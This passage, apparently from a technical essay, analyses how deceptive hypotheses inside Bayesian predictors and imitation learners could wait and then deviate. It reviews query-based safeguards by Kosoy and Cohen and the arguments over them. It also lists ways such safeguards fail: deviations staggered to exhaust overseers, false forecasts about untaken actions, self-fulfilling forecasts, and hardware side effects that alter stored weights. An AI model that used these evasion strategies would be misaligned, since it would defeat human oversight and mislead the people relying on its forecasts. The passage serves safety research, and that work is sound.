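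Cohen pointed out that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, because each answer rules out some hypotheses. The catastrophic decision is the last one that needs a question, because the answer rules out every remaining deceptive hypothesis. With 1,024 hypotheses, this means about 512 questions on average if the catastrophic decision is equally likely to come at any point, and at most 1,023. Cohen agreed with Christiano that the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w.

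A majority vote would err only once in this case, well within its limit of ten, but the error would be the catastrophe.

Learning theorists have studied this trade-off between errors and questions without considering deceptive hypotheses. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) defines, for any set of hypotheses, a measure of how many times a learner must abstain to keep its mistakes below a given number. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes learners that may abstain but never make mistakes, and explains that allowing a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of abstentions.

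In the example with 1,024 hypotheses, allowing one error cuts the worst case from 1,023 questions to 61. Suppose the predictor asks only when at least 32 hypotheses predict each answer, and otherwise follows the majority. Each question then removes at least 32 hypotheses, so the predictor asks at most 31 times. If it follows the majority and is wrong, fewer than 32 hypotheses remain. It can then ask at every later disagreement, which adds at most 30 questions.

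Asking less often is dangerous when some hypotheses are deceptive. In Christiano's case, the predictor would follow the majority without asking until the catastrophic decision, where it would make its one permitted error.

### How large the crowd is

Christiano guessed that the correct model of a person has a prior weight w below 2^(−10^14), so needing a number of questions proportional to 1/w would be absurd. But if early data quickly exclude most wrong hypotheses, as Cohen expected, each question at first removes a large share of the weight, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. If this fast phase ends, the number of further questions depends on the ratio of deceptive to true weight, and Cohen thought a number proportional to that ratio "doesn't seem very bad".

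Cohen also gave two reasons to expect the fast phase to continue even among deceptive hypotheses. First, some moments are especially good for deviating, so a fair share of these hypotheses should deviate at similar times. Second, hypotheses with different aims must make different false predictions to have different effects. Those that deviate at the same moment would then split their weight among several false answers, and one question would expose them all.

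Christiano replied that competent deceptive hypotheses deviate rarely, each with a probability per step below one divided by the feasible length of training. At any given step, nearly all of them would still be predicting correctly, so a question would remove only a few. On this view, the fast phase must end if there are any deceptive hypotheses.

One question is enough to stop a single hypothesis, whatever its weight, so the number of questions is proportional to the ratio only if many separate hypotheses each outweigh the true one. Christiano answered that there would be many. If a deceptive program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, about 2^100 deceptive programs should be no longer than the true one, because "you could literally add garbage bits" to the short one. Cohen accepted this.

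Programs that make identical predictions fail together, so one question is enough for all of them. The argument therefore works only if the extra bits change when the hypothesis deviates. A deceptive program with a ten-bit advantage could use those bits to specify any one of 1,024 dates. This produces a set of hypotheses like the one in the example, each with about as much weight as the true hypothesis. A 100-bit advantage allows 2^100 dates, but the number of hypotheses that matter can be no larger than the number of forecasts the predictor makes, which is far smaller.

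### Kosoy's scheme

Kosoy's rule for when to ask makes the cost explicit. It uses two numbers that the designer has to know or guess:

- ε is an upper limit on the total prior weight of all deceptive hypotheses.
- δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The predictor discards every hypothesis with less weight than this at the start.

All hypotheses are deterministic and each action is 0 or 1. Let p₀ be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that have made no error so far and now predict 0, and p₁ the same for 1. The predictor then does the following:

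output 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0

output 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0

otherwise ask

If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, 0 would still have more weight than 1 after removing every deceptive hypothesis. The output is therefore the same as it would be with only the benign hypotheses, and Kosoy assumes that this output is safe.

The predictor asks only if the two sides differ by at most ε. While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, this means the sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. It takes roughly log₂(1/ε) such questions to bring the remaining weight down to about ε. After that, each question still removes at least one hypothesis, and every hypothesis weighs at least δ, so there can be only about ε/δ more. The total is roughly

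log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

For example, if the deceptive hypotheses together have weight ε = 2^−10, the true one has weight δ = 2^−20, and benign hypotheses have the rest, the predictor asks roughly 10 + 1,024 questions. If ε is smaller than δ, discarding the low-weight hypotheses removes all the deceptive ones, and only the logarithmic part matters. If ε/δ is 2^100, which Christiano thinks quite possible, the rule allows about 10^30 questions. Answering them at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

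Kosoy's safety assumption is also strong. In the same thread she noted that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She would prefer to assume that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a description of the person.

Christiano raised two practical problems. An efficient learning system will probably evaluate one hypothesis most of the time, as MAP prediction does, and running all the hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for every forecast by ε/δ. Many systems might also stop to ask at the same moment, when waiting is dangerous. On the first problem, Kosoy replied that an efficient system can probably consider several plausible hypotheses, since the deceptive hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm whose agents know about both their own world and the one they are imitating.

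The size of ε/δ therefore determines whether asking is practical, and the participants never agreed on that size. Cohen remained sceptical of the arguments for a large ratio. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they think Christiano's 2016 argument and a 2019 argument about deceptive models by Hubinger and colleagues both fail.

### An imitator that takes the lowest probability

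Unlike Kosoy's rule, the imitation program of Cohen and colleagues covers people who sometimes choose differently in the same situation. It ranks hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives that action. If these hypotheses disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the program asks the person to choose.

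Suppose the person chooses between A and B with equal probability, and a deceptive hypothesis in the top set gives A 40% and B 60%. The lowest probabilities are 40% for A and 50% for B, so the program asks the person the remaining 10% of the time. Half of the person's answers are A, so A happens 45% of the time and B 55%.

The deceptive hypothesis can therefore make an action less likely, but it can do little to make one more likely. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the program is never more likely than the person to take an action without asking. Counting the times it asks, an action that the person takes with probability p has a total probability of at most p(1 + θ), where θ is the chance of asking, so an action the person would never take has probability zero. Cohen described the small shift in the example as the best a deceptive hypothesis could do once its agents see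 that the true one will stay in the top set.

The method depends on keeping the true hypothesis in the top set. Its weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight w, so it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, that probability is at least 99.9%. The designers have to guess w to set α, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general advice on how to do so.

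A smaller α is safer but lets in more deceptive hypotheses, each of which can trigger a question. Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit on the questions. If the person has A possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of θ over all time is at most

A · α^−3 · (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite, so the program must ask less and less often, although it may never stop. Since α must be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness of their approach.

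With α again a thousandth of w, the formula gives about 5 × 10^22 for the 1,024 hypotheses. The true maximum is 1,023, because the hypotheses are deterministic and each question excludes at least one of them. Cohen and colleagues say they found only a roundabout proof and do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

The paper's final theorem shows that a bad event, even one that takes many steps, is unlikely with the program if it would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge. With the same numbers, the theorem's upper limit on the event's probability with the program falls below 1 only if its probability with the person in charge is under about 10^−16,000,000, even over a single step. So the theorem shows in principle that such events stay unlikely, but it gives no usable figure here.

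In a simulated test, the program asked far less often than these formulas allow. It imitated a travel agency employee who passes on four yes-or-no restaurant preferences for each of three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses and α set to 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps, the program asked about 487 times on average in 20 runs, and no client left the agency. Clients needed a recommendation on only about three eighths of the steps, and the program asked on roughly 4% of those. But every hypothesis in the test gave fixed probabilities and none was deceptive. The test therefore measured how quickly ordinary uncertainty fades, and it provides little evidence about many hypotheses that wait and then deviate one by one.

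### Whether the hypotheses would coordinate

Deceptive hypotheses cause the most trouble as a group if they deviate at different times, because each one then takes a separate question to remove. Cohen argued that the agents in any one hypothesis have no incentive to help with this. Spreading out the deviations is a public good for the deceptive hypotheses, because it exhausts the people who answer the questions and so benefits whichever hypotheses are left. But a hypothesis gains nothing by deviating at an inconvenient moment. Each will instead deviate when it matters most to its own agents, so many will deviate at the same time and a single question will remove them all.

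Christiano thought that competition would spread the deviations out anyway. If a question is almost certain at a popular moment, agents do better to deviate at a less popular one. Suppose people are willing to answer a billion questions and there are a billion competent deceptive hypotheses. If no question was asked at one of the billion best opportunities, one of the hypotheses should have used it. People should therefore expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth to the agents.

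Cohen replied that this gets the order of events wrong. Disagreement triggers the question, so people don't have to choose in advance which moments to check. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, a deviation can't go unnoticed. Agents who understand this can only hope that others will deviate first and that the operators will eventually tire of answering and raise α. Cohen doubted that any would go first. Cohen also cared about the long-run share of steps that need a question, so a deviation that comes late enough could count as a success for the people.

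Christiano's argument applies if people set a fixed limit on how many questions they answer. Suppose they answer 100 questions in the example and then follow the majority. If the first 100 deceptive hypotheses deviate one at a time, the remaining 923 can deviate together and win the vote by 923 to 1. If people set no limit, the deceptive hypotheses can only delay them, but with 2^100 hypotheses the delay could take up all the time they have.

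Hubinger saw no reason why capable agents could not solve such a coordination problem. Cohen answered that the agents act once and cannot affect each other. If two cooperate, a third gains just as much without cooperating, and the prior certainly contains some that would not cooperate. The cooperators would have to help everyone, including those that do not cooperate, which Cohen considered a bad decision under any theory of rational choice.

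Hubinger pointed out that the prior also contains hypotheses that cooperate regardless, and that these should outlast the others. Cohen thought that the cooperative hypotheses would need longer descriptions, which lowers their prior weight, and that they could outcompete the rest only by getting a larger share of the benefits. Similarly, people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen lose it to people who don't wait.

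Hubinger seems right that deceptive hypotheses that wait longer to deviate outlast the others. Posterior weight depends only on predictions, so a hypothesis that deviates early loses its weight whatever its agents gained. But waiting does not raise a hypothesis's odds against the true one, so it helps only if the hypothesis started far enough ahead. Another commenter suggested that agents might cooperate for a different reason, because they would rather see any deceptive hypothesis succeed than take a tiny chance of succeeding themselves. Cohen expected this to be uncommon, because a world shaped by strangers' aims would probably be worth as little to them as one shaped by ours.

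Koen Holtman described a case in which the hypotheses deviate together without having agreed to. Each one is a planner with its own goal, and all of them use the same accurate model of the world. The person they imitate works alone beside the machine and has a hammer to smash it with if it does anything unexpected. Every planner therefore behaves as the person expects until the person is distracted, and then chooses to kill the person. Their goals lead to different actions only after that.

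Cohen agreed this was a reasonable scenario and said the program would handle it. The true hypothesis gives the killing a probability of zero, so the program asks the person instead, and the answer excludes all the planners at once. The program may rarely ask by then, but the deviation itself triggers a question at the right time.

Holtman then worked out how small α has to be. Suppose there are 10^10 hypotheses with equal weights and α is 10^−4. The top set can then hold only 10,000 of them, and the chance that the true one is among them is one in a million. The program would almost certainly kill the person. If α is below 10^−10, the top set includes every hypothesis and the program asks. When the deceptive hypotheses all deviate at once, the program needs to ask only one question, provided α is small enough to admit the true hypothesis. But with α that small, the program may have to ask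 billions of questions if they deviate at different times. Holtman also doubted, for the same reason as Hubinger, that a prior based on program length would help.

Holtman noticed that the theorems remain formally true even in the version that ends badly. Once the person is dead, they do nothing when the program asks, and the program eventually learns to do nothing as well. Its behaviour has then converged to the person's, as the theorem guarantees.

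## Conditions under which the cap fails

The cap on deviations requires that the true hypothesis is in the mixture, that hypotheses never regain lost weight, that an observation follows every forecast, and that forecasts do not influence the outcomes they describe. Real predictors can violate all of these assumptions, and in most cases we can work out what replaces the cap.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

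A predictor that runs on a real computer almost certainly lacks the true hypothesis, because simulating the physical process that produces its data would take far more computation than anyone has. Its best hypotheses have to take shortcuts. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano expects the simplest good predictor that fits on a computer to work out which aspects of reality matter for its predictions and focus on those.

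The best benign hypothesis then takes the place of the true one in the odds, and every bit by which the deceptive hypothesis outpredicts it adds to the log loss the deceptive hypothesis can afford:

deviation budget = log prior ratio + predictive advantage

The predictive advantage is the log loss of the best benign hypothesis minus that of the deceptive one, summed over the observations on which the deceptive hypothesis did not deviate. The log prior ratio is fixed, but the advantage can grow as long as the data continue.

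Suppose the deceptive hypothesis gains 0.01 bits on the benign hypothesis per observation. After 664 observations it has gained 6.64 bits, which offsets one deviation in which it assigns the actual outcome 1% of the probability that the benign hypothesis does. It can deviate like this every 664 observations indefinitely, and its odds return to the same level each time.

| Advantage per observation (bits) | Error of the benign hypothesis on a toss-up that would produce it | Observations needed for each deviation | Deviations per million observations |
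|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 percentage points | 66 | 15,051 |
| 0.01 | 5.9 points | 664 | 1,505 |
| 0.001 | 1.9 points | 6,644 | 150 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6 points | 66,439 | 15 |

The second column assumes that the deceptive hypothesis gives the correct 50% whenever it does not deviate. An error of six points on toss-ups by the benign hypothesis is enough for the second row, though a hypothesis with that error would still count as a good forecaster in most fields.

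The prior also matters much less. If Cohen is right that the deceptive hypothesis starts with a lower prior, and the gap is, for example, 10 bits, an advantage of 0.01 bits per observation closes it in a thousand observations.

The standard guarantee still holds, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds the benign hypothesis's by at most a constant. But the deceptive hypothesis lowers the mixture's loss by 6.64 bits in tiny amounts and then adds them all back in a single forecast, which can do far more harm than the small reductions did good.

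A deceptive hypothesis may not need to predict better on average to gain a large lead. Suppose a coin is fair, the benign hypothesis gives heads 40%, and the deceptive one gives it 60%. Each toss moves the log odds by 0.585 bits, up or down with equal chance. Ville's inequality doesn't apply, because neither hypothesis is true. After a thousand tosses, one of them is typically ahead by about 18 bits, and because the log odds follow a random walk, the deceptive hypothesis's lead eventually passes any level. If it can wait for a large enough lead, it can then use that lead to deviate, though the average waiting time is infinite.

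Christiano answers that the predictor has to be "epistemically competitive" with the agents inside its hypotheses, meaning that it must know what they know. If they have noticed that a certain class of decisions matters more and simulate only those, the predictor should notice this too and prioritize its decisions in those cases. The agents would then have no predictive advantage. Christiano thinks a predictor without this property would have other problems anyway. The requirement is severe, though, because the table shows that even a small gap in knowledge is enough for the cap to fail.

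Kosoy hopes for a kind of transitivity, in which a predictor that finds a hypothesis also finds any better hypothesis that the first one finds. She doesn't know how to prove this but considers it plausible. She also works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe only the parts of reality that the predictor has the computing power to model and leave the rest unspecified. Such a partial hypothesis could be true even if no complete one fits on the computer. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether this would work.

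### An expert that lies and recovers

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, calculate how much damage a malicious expert can do to a forecaster. In each round, two experts each predict 0 or 1. The honest expert is right with probability μ. The malicious expert knows the outcome in advance and chooses each time whether to tell the truth. The forecaster predicts the weighted average of the two experts' predictions, and its loss is the distance between this average and the outcome.

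The forecaster uses multiplicative weights, which multiplies an expert's weight by a constant ε, between 0 and 1, after each mistake. This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that always give their answer probability 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 1/2, for example, the forecaster treats each expert as giving its answer probability 2/3.

Someone who followed only the honest expert would lose 1 − μ per round. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* that a malicious expert who has to plan every lie in advance can do almost no better than lie every time. The forecaster soon ignores such an expert, and the forecaster's average loss tends to 1 − μ. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that if the malicious expert can react to events, the average loss stays above 1 − μ forever, though it cannot exceed 1 − μ² in the long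 run.

In the strategy behind the lower bound, the malicious expert lies whenever it holds half the total weight and tells the truth otherwise. Suppose the honest expert is right 90% of the time (μ = 0.9), each mistake halves an expert's weight (ε = 1/2), and both experts start with equal weight. If the malicious expert lies and the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's share falls to one third. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores its share to one half. In the long run it lies in 10% of rounds, as often as the honest expert errs. The forecaster loses 0.115 per round instead of 0.1, or 15,000 extra over a million rounds.

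Punishing mistakes more harshly doesn't help. With ε at one tenth, the same strategy raises the loss to 0.137, because the honest expert also loses more weight for its mistakes. The upper limit, 1 − μ², is 0.19 for every ε. Having several honest experts doesn't help much either. In simulations by Etesami and colleagues, a malicious expert did about as much damage against four equally accurate honest experts as against one honest expert with their combined weight.

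The cap fails because the malicious expert is better informed than any other hypothesis available to the forecaster. When the mixture contains the true hypothesis, no expert can know in advance how a fair toss will land. Here the malicious expert knows outcomes that the honest expert gets wrong, and each of those mistakes gives the malicious expert enough relative weight to lie again.

Bayraktar and colleagues also show that if the penalty for a mistake shrinks as one over the square root of the round number, the average loss tends to 1 − μ whatever the malicious expert does. Their proof limits the extra loss to about 1,180 over a million rounds. However, a small penalty protects the average but leaves any single important round less protected. By round 10,000, each mistake reduces an expert's odds by only 2.3%, so a trusted expert could lie about 30 times, with the honest expert right each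 time, before those odds halved.

### Bayes with the wrong kind of hypothesis

A Bayesian mixture that lacks the true hypothesis can predict badly even if none of its hypotheses is deceptive. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, study classifiers, which are rules that assign 0 or 1 to each example. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so a common method assumes that each classifier has its own error rate, constant across examples, and puts a prior on that rate. Grünwald and Langford built a problem in which this assumption is false.

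The classification problem has one good classifier, which errs at random on, say, 20% of examples, and infinitely many bad ones. In one version, 70% of the examples are hard. The bad classifiers guess on the hard examples and get the easy ones right, so each has a true error rate of 35%.

After 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of them hard, a given bad classifier has guessed every hard one correctly with probability 2^−7000. But there are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one of the first 2^7000 or so has probably done it. If the prior decreases slowly enough along the list, that classifier starts with a weight of very roughly 2^−7000, which puts it about 7,000 bits behind, and it loses nothing after that. The good classifier loses 0.722 bits per example on average, or about 7,220 bits in total, so the lucky bad classifier ends up ahead by roughly 200 bits.

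MAP prediction then follows the lucky classifier, which errs on 35% of new examples. Once that classifier makes a mistake, another with a perfect record replaces it. More data never help, because the good classifier's loss and the length of the list needed to find a lucky one grow together. When the best possible error rate is 20%, MAP's error rate can stay at any value up to about 36%, and that of the full Bayesian average at values up to 25.9%. This happens even if the prior gives the correct chance that each classifier is the best one, because the fault is in how the classifiers are converted into probabilities.

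Grünwald and Langford also bound the full average's error rate, using the same kind of counting that gives the cap. The full average loses at least one bit on each wrong answer, and its total loss is at most the good classifier's plus a slowly growing term. Its long-run error rate is therefore at most 0.722. Random guessing would have a lower error rate, so this bound is very weak here.

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, found the exact worst case for a close relative of MAP that picks the classifier with the shortest combined length of its description and the list of its mistakes. If the best error is 20%, the rule's error can approach 39.4% but not exceed it. They also show that weighting the description length more heavily as the data grow, for example by multiplying it by the square root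 of the number of examples, brings the error down to the best possible.

This cure could do harm against a deceptive hypothesis. With 10,000 examples, it multiplies description lengths by 100, which rules out the lucky classifiers because their descriptions are long. But the deceptive hypotheses that worry Christiano have short descriptions. If one has a description 10 bits shorter than that of its best benign rival, its lead now counts as 1,000 bits, enough for 150 deviations of 6.64 bits each.

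### Weights that recover

The cap also assumes that past losses permanently count against a hypothesis's weight. Some methods deliberately reduce the effect of past losses, because the hypothesis that predicts best may change over time. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compare a predictor with the best way of cutting the data into segments and choosing one expert for each. Their fixed-share rule adds a step after every Bayesian update. In the version described in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019), this step moves a fraction α of each hypothesis's weight to the others in equal parts. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out that the rule is an ordinary Bayesian mixture when α is zero.

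Take two hypotheses, one true and one deceptive, and let α be 0.001. The deceptive one deviates with complete certainty and drops to zero, which in an ordinary mixture would be the end of it. From then on it copies the true one, and after n observations its weight is

½ · (1 − (1 − 2α)^n)

After 500 observations this is 32%. In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012), each hypothesis also shares weight with itself, which halves the speed and lowers the figure to 20%. In that version, no weight falls below α divided by the number of hypotheses, as *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) notes for an investment method built on it.

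Sharing weight equally between two hypotheses never raises the deceptive one above one half, but sharing it in proportion to the prior can. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth) likens this kind of sharing to a weak restart. If the prior favors the deceptive hypothesis by 1024 to 1, its weight is back above one half about 700 observations after it deviates, and above 90% after about 2,300. It can then deviate again, any number of times, with the same wait each time.

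The guarantee for the mixture changes accordingly. The true hypothesis keeps at least 1 − α of its weight at each sharing step, so over n observations

log loss of the mixture − log loss of the true hypothesis ≤ log₂(1/w) + n · log₂(1/(1 − α))

With α at 0.001, the last term grows by 0.00144 bits per observation. Over a million observations it allows 1,443 extra bits, enough for 434 forecasts that give the correct answer a probability of only 10%. The cap then limits only how often the mixture can err this badly, to about once in every 2,300 observations.

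How quickly a deceptive hypothesis recovers depends on which hypotheses receive the shared weight. In the worked example the fair coin has 99.9% of the prior, so sharing in proportion to the prior would give nearly all the shared weight to the coin, and the deceptive hypothesis would need about 700,000 observations to get back above one half. Koolen and colleagues describe a different method, which mixes in a little of all the past posteriors. Any model that once did well then recovers quickly, and on many natural data sets this works better than fixed share. A deceptive hypothesis with a long good record would also recover quickly, getting back above one half after about 700 observations.

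A predictor can handle changing data without forgetting if its mixture includes, from the start, a hypothesis that describes the change. The ordinary cap then applies. Predictors that lack such a hypothesis can share weight among their hypotheses, which makes them more flexible but loses the permanent record of each hypothesis's past performance.

### Forecasts that no observation checks

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis loses weight only if an observation contradicts its forecast. Suppose people have to choose between A and B, and the agents in a deceptive hypothesis want them to choose A. The hypothesis gives an accurate forecast for A and falsely predicts that B would end in disaster. People choose A, the outcome matches the forecast, and nobody learns what B would have done. The hypothesis loses no weight for the lie, so the agents can repeat it at every choice.

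In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen assumes that a treacherous model errs only once. This assumption applies to programs that imitate a person. In reinforcement learning, where a program chooses actions by the reward it expects from them, Cohen says treacherous models "can err repeatedly on off-policy predictions", meaning predictions about actions the program doesn't take.

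Occasional tests restore the cap in a weaker form. If people try B anyway on 1% of occasions, they expose about one false prediction in a hundred. In the worked example, the second exposed deviation takes the deceptive hypothesis below the true one, so it could make about 200 false predictions on average before losing its lead. But few people would try an option that a forecaster with an excellent record calls disastrous, even 1% of the time.

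Learning theorists study a similar problem under the name apple tasting, because someone sorting apples can tell whether one is bad only by biting into it. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), a learner predicts 0 or 1 with the help of experts and sees the true answer only after predicting 1. One of its arguments, put into round numbers, has 101 experts and 10,000 rounds, split into 100 phases of 100 rounds. In each phase a different expert predicts 1 and all the others predict 0. Whenever the learner predicts 1, the answer is 0.

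A learner that tests the lone expert in every phase therefore makes 100 mistakes. If it skips a phase, that phase's expert may have been right in all 100 rounds, in which case the learner also makes 100 mistakes, so no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer. If every answer were visible, a majority vote among 101 experts, one of them perfect, would err at most six times. Hiding answers can therefore change the limit on mistakes from one that grows with the logarithm of the number of experts to one that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

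The cap can also fail when outcomes arrive late. Jessica Taylor's post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people asking a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so the real answer arrives a year later. If people asked such a question every day, a deceptive hypothesis that outweighed the true one could give 365 false forecasts before the first outcome reduced its weight. One false forecast might be enough, because it could be a manipulative message that lets whoever wrote it take over the system.

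A comment under the post adds that the designers of a malicious hypothesis would presumably make it differ from the correct one only at late times, so no amount of earlier observation would expose it. If the weights stop changing when training ends, answers that arrive afterward cannot reduce the hypothesis's weight.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A false forecast can also become true because people believe it. Suppose a bank fails with probability 95% if the published chance of failure is above 50%, because depositors panic, and with probability 5% otherwise. A published forecast of either 5% or 95% would be accurate. A benign hypothesis that ignores the panic assigns 5% to failure, and a deceptive one with 99.9% of the weight assigns 95%. The published mixture forecast is 94.9%, so depositors panic and the bank usually fails.

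The deceptive hypothesis gains weight from this. The benign hypothesis loses 4.25 bits relative to it when the bank fails and gains the same amount when the bank survives, for an average loss of 3.82 bits, so a deviation of this kind adds to the budget. Adding a hypothesis that models the panic correctly would not change much. It would also assign 95% once the mixture's forecast is above 50%, so its weight relative to the deceptive hypothesis would stay the same. Log loss measures whether a forecast matched the outcome, and each possible outcome here has a forecast that matches it.

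A hypothesis that models the panic also has to compute the predictor's own forecast, which averages over all the hypotheses, including this one. No program can compute the Solomonoff mixture, so for that predictor this is impossible in general. The mixture's guarantee covers only worlds that a program can generate, so it may not cover a world that reacts to the mixture's exact forecasts. A mixture that a computer can run has a milder form of this problem, because a hypothesis that reruns the whole predictor needs more computation than the predictor has.

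Cohen avoids this difficulty in imitation learning, where the program only has to model a person and can be bigger than that person. For a predictor that models the whole world, Cohen suggests a theoretical solution. If the walls of the computer never break while it runs, a model of the outside world, conditioned on the walls holding, is as true as a complete model. The predictor then has a true hypothesis that need not contain the predictor itself. This restores the guarantee of accuracy, but it doesn't determine whether the predictor makes the forecast that ruins the bank or the one that saves it.

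### Side effects of computation

Cohen's condition about the walls assumes away one kind of attack. In the mathematics, a hypothesis affects the world only through the probabilities it reports, but evaluating it on a real machine also takes time, draws power and changes the contents of memory. On some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads the same row can flip bits in neighbouring rows it has no permission to write to. If the agents in a hypothesis knew what hardware was running them, they might choose computations that altered the stored weights while keeping every forecast accurate.

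The attack uses no bits, so no revised budget can cover it. Its plausibility depends on what the agents can find out. Cohen doubts that agents in a simulated world could learn even which output their own program produces, and the layout of a memory chip is much harder to guess. Hubinger's deceptive planner, which learns from internet text, could know a good deal about computers. Engineers can make such attacks harder by isolating the process that evaluates each hypothesis, but that protection comes from the hardware and software, not from Bayes' rule.

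Kosoy points to a related gap in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. "The user takes action a" and "the AI takes action a" are physically different events, and an attack might exploit the difference. For example, a hypothesis could predict the person's own actions perfectly and still be wrong about the occasions when the program acts in the person's place. The program learns only from the person's actions, so no observation would count against that hypothesis.

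## What the model changes in the idea of a treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom examines a plan to test whether an AI system is safe by keeping it in a closed environment, watching what it does, and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom objects that an unfriendly system would also behave well if it was intelligent enough to see that good behaviour leads to release. It would cooperate while it was weak, then pursue its own goals without warning once it was too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Safety records could even keep improving beforehand. For example, if driverless cars crash less often with every improvement in their software, people may conclude that smarter systems are safer, and the evidence would support that conclusion until the turn.

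A deceptive hypothesis follows the same strategy as an agent planning a treacherous turn, and its good record is just as uninformative, because making the same predictions as the true hypothesis leaves the odds between them unchanged. Most other features of the turn are different in a Bayesian mixture.

### One agent or one hypothesis among many

Bostrom's agent controls its own actions, so the whole system turns at once, whereas a deceptive hypothesis influences a forecast only in proportion to its posterior weight. The predictor that contains the hypothesis has no hidden goal, and it averages and updates by the same rule before and after the hypothesis deviates.

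Bostrom's agent waits until its abilities exceed those of the people who could stop it. From the first observation, simulated agents could be far more intelligent than anyone outside the simulation, but a hypothesis with 0.1% of the weight barely moves the output. Its agents need weight, and they may get nearly all of it early. In the worked example, the deceptive hypothesis has 99.8% of the weight after twenty observations. After that, correct forecasts add almost no weight, so the hypothesis is about as dangerous after twenty of them as after a million, and its agents wait only for higher stakes.

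Bostrom's agent also has to succeed completely, because people can shut it down if its attempt fails. If it succeeds, nobody is left to penalize it. A deceptive hypothesis loses weight whenever an observation contradicts one of its false forecasts, whether or not the forecast achieved anything, but it can try again after a failure. With a 100-bit lead, it can make 16 deviations of the size in the worked example and forecast accurately in between. The harm could then come as a series of errors that look like ordinary mistakes.

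In Bostrom's story, people can correct a treacherous turn only if they notice it and are still able to act. In a Bayesian mixture, the true hypothesis gains weight relative to the deceptive one after each exposed deviation, even if nobody realises that the error was deliberate. This correction works only while the predictor keeps running and updating on outcomes. If acting on one false forecast lets someone seize the machine, the weights never change again, and the result is a treacherous turn in Bostrom's full sense.

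A treacherous turn can happen without pretence. Bostrom describes a system that wants to make its sponsor happy and does so in the intended ways until it can implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Abram Demski, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), uses "treacherous turn" for any case where a system performs well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals, with or without deception. Under Bayes' rule, a program that contains no agents and switches its forecast on a fixed date loses as many bits as one whose agents planned the same switch.

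Whether a treacherous turn will happen is a yes-or-no question for a single agent. A mixture over all short programs is certain to include some that deviate, so it is more useful to ask how large the log prior ratio is, how much harm the deviations that ratio allows can do, and whether the predictor still uses a true hypothesis.

Demski rejects the claim that a hypothesis containing an agent must be longer than one that just describes the world. Nobody knows how to prove such a bound, and Demski says that having one would leave no problem to solve. Demski also suggests that a short string of added code might turn any hypothesis into a treacherous one. On its own, this would be a mild threat to a full mixture. If the string took 20 bits, the altered copy would start with about a millionth of the original's prior weight, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever catching up would be at most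 one in a million. The dangerous hypotheses are those shorter than the true one for some other reason, such as the ones Christiano describes.

Demski considers defining a treacherous turn as ordinary generalisation error, meaning error on data the system has not seen. Existing learning theory could then limit such error, but the limit would not rule out the million-dollar error. Demski therefore suggests weighting accuracy by importance, although this requires knowing in advance which forecasts are important.

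A full mixture always uses the true hypothesis in its predictions if it contains one. MAP prediction may never use it, and a trained neural network may not contain a separate true hypothesis.

### From mixtures to trained networks

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent. They start with random parameters (the numbers that determine what the network computes) and change them in many small steps that each reduce the loss on the training data. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the Bayesian updating in Cohen's paper corresponds to the training process. It selects among models that may themselves be agents, and it can select the wrong one, such as a simulated civilisation that predicts well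 until it has an opportunity to deviate. The problem therefore arises even with perfect Bayesian learning. Hubinger accepted this but still thought most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent falls short of perfect Bayesian learning.

A Bayesian mixture keeps many hypotheses, so when one deviates, the weight it loses goes to others that forecast better. Gradient descent, by contrast, produces one network, and if that network is deceptive, Hubinger says it is "cold comfort" that a correct one exists somewhere among the possible parameter settings. If the network makes a false forecast during training, the next step changes its parameters, but only slightly. That change might weaken its tendency to deceive, or it might only improve its ability to recognise which forecasts the trainers check, and the cap doesn't determine which.

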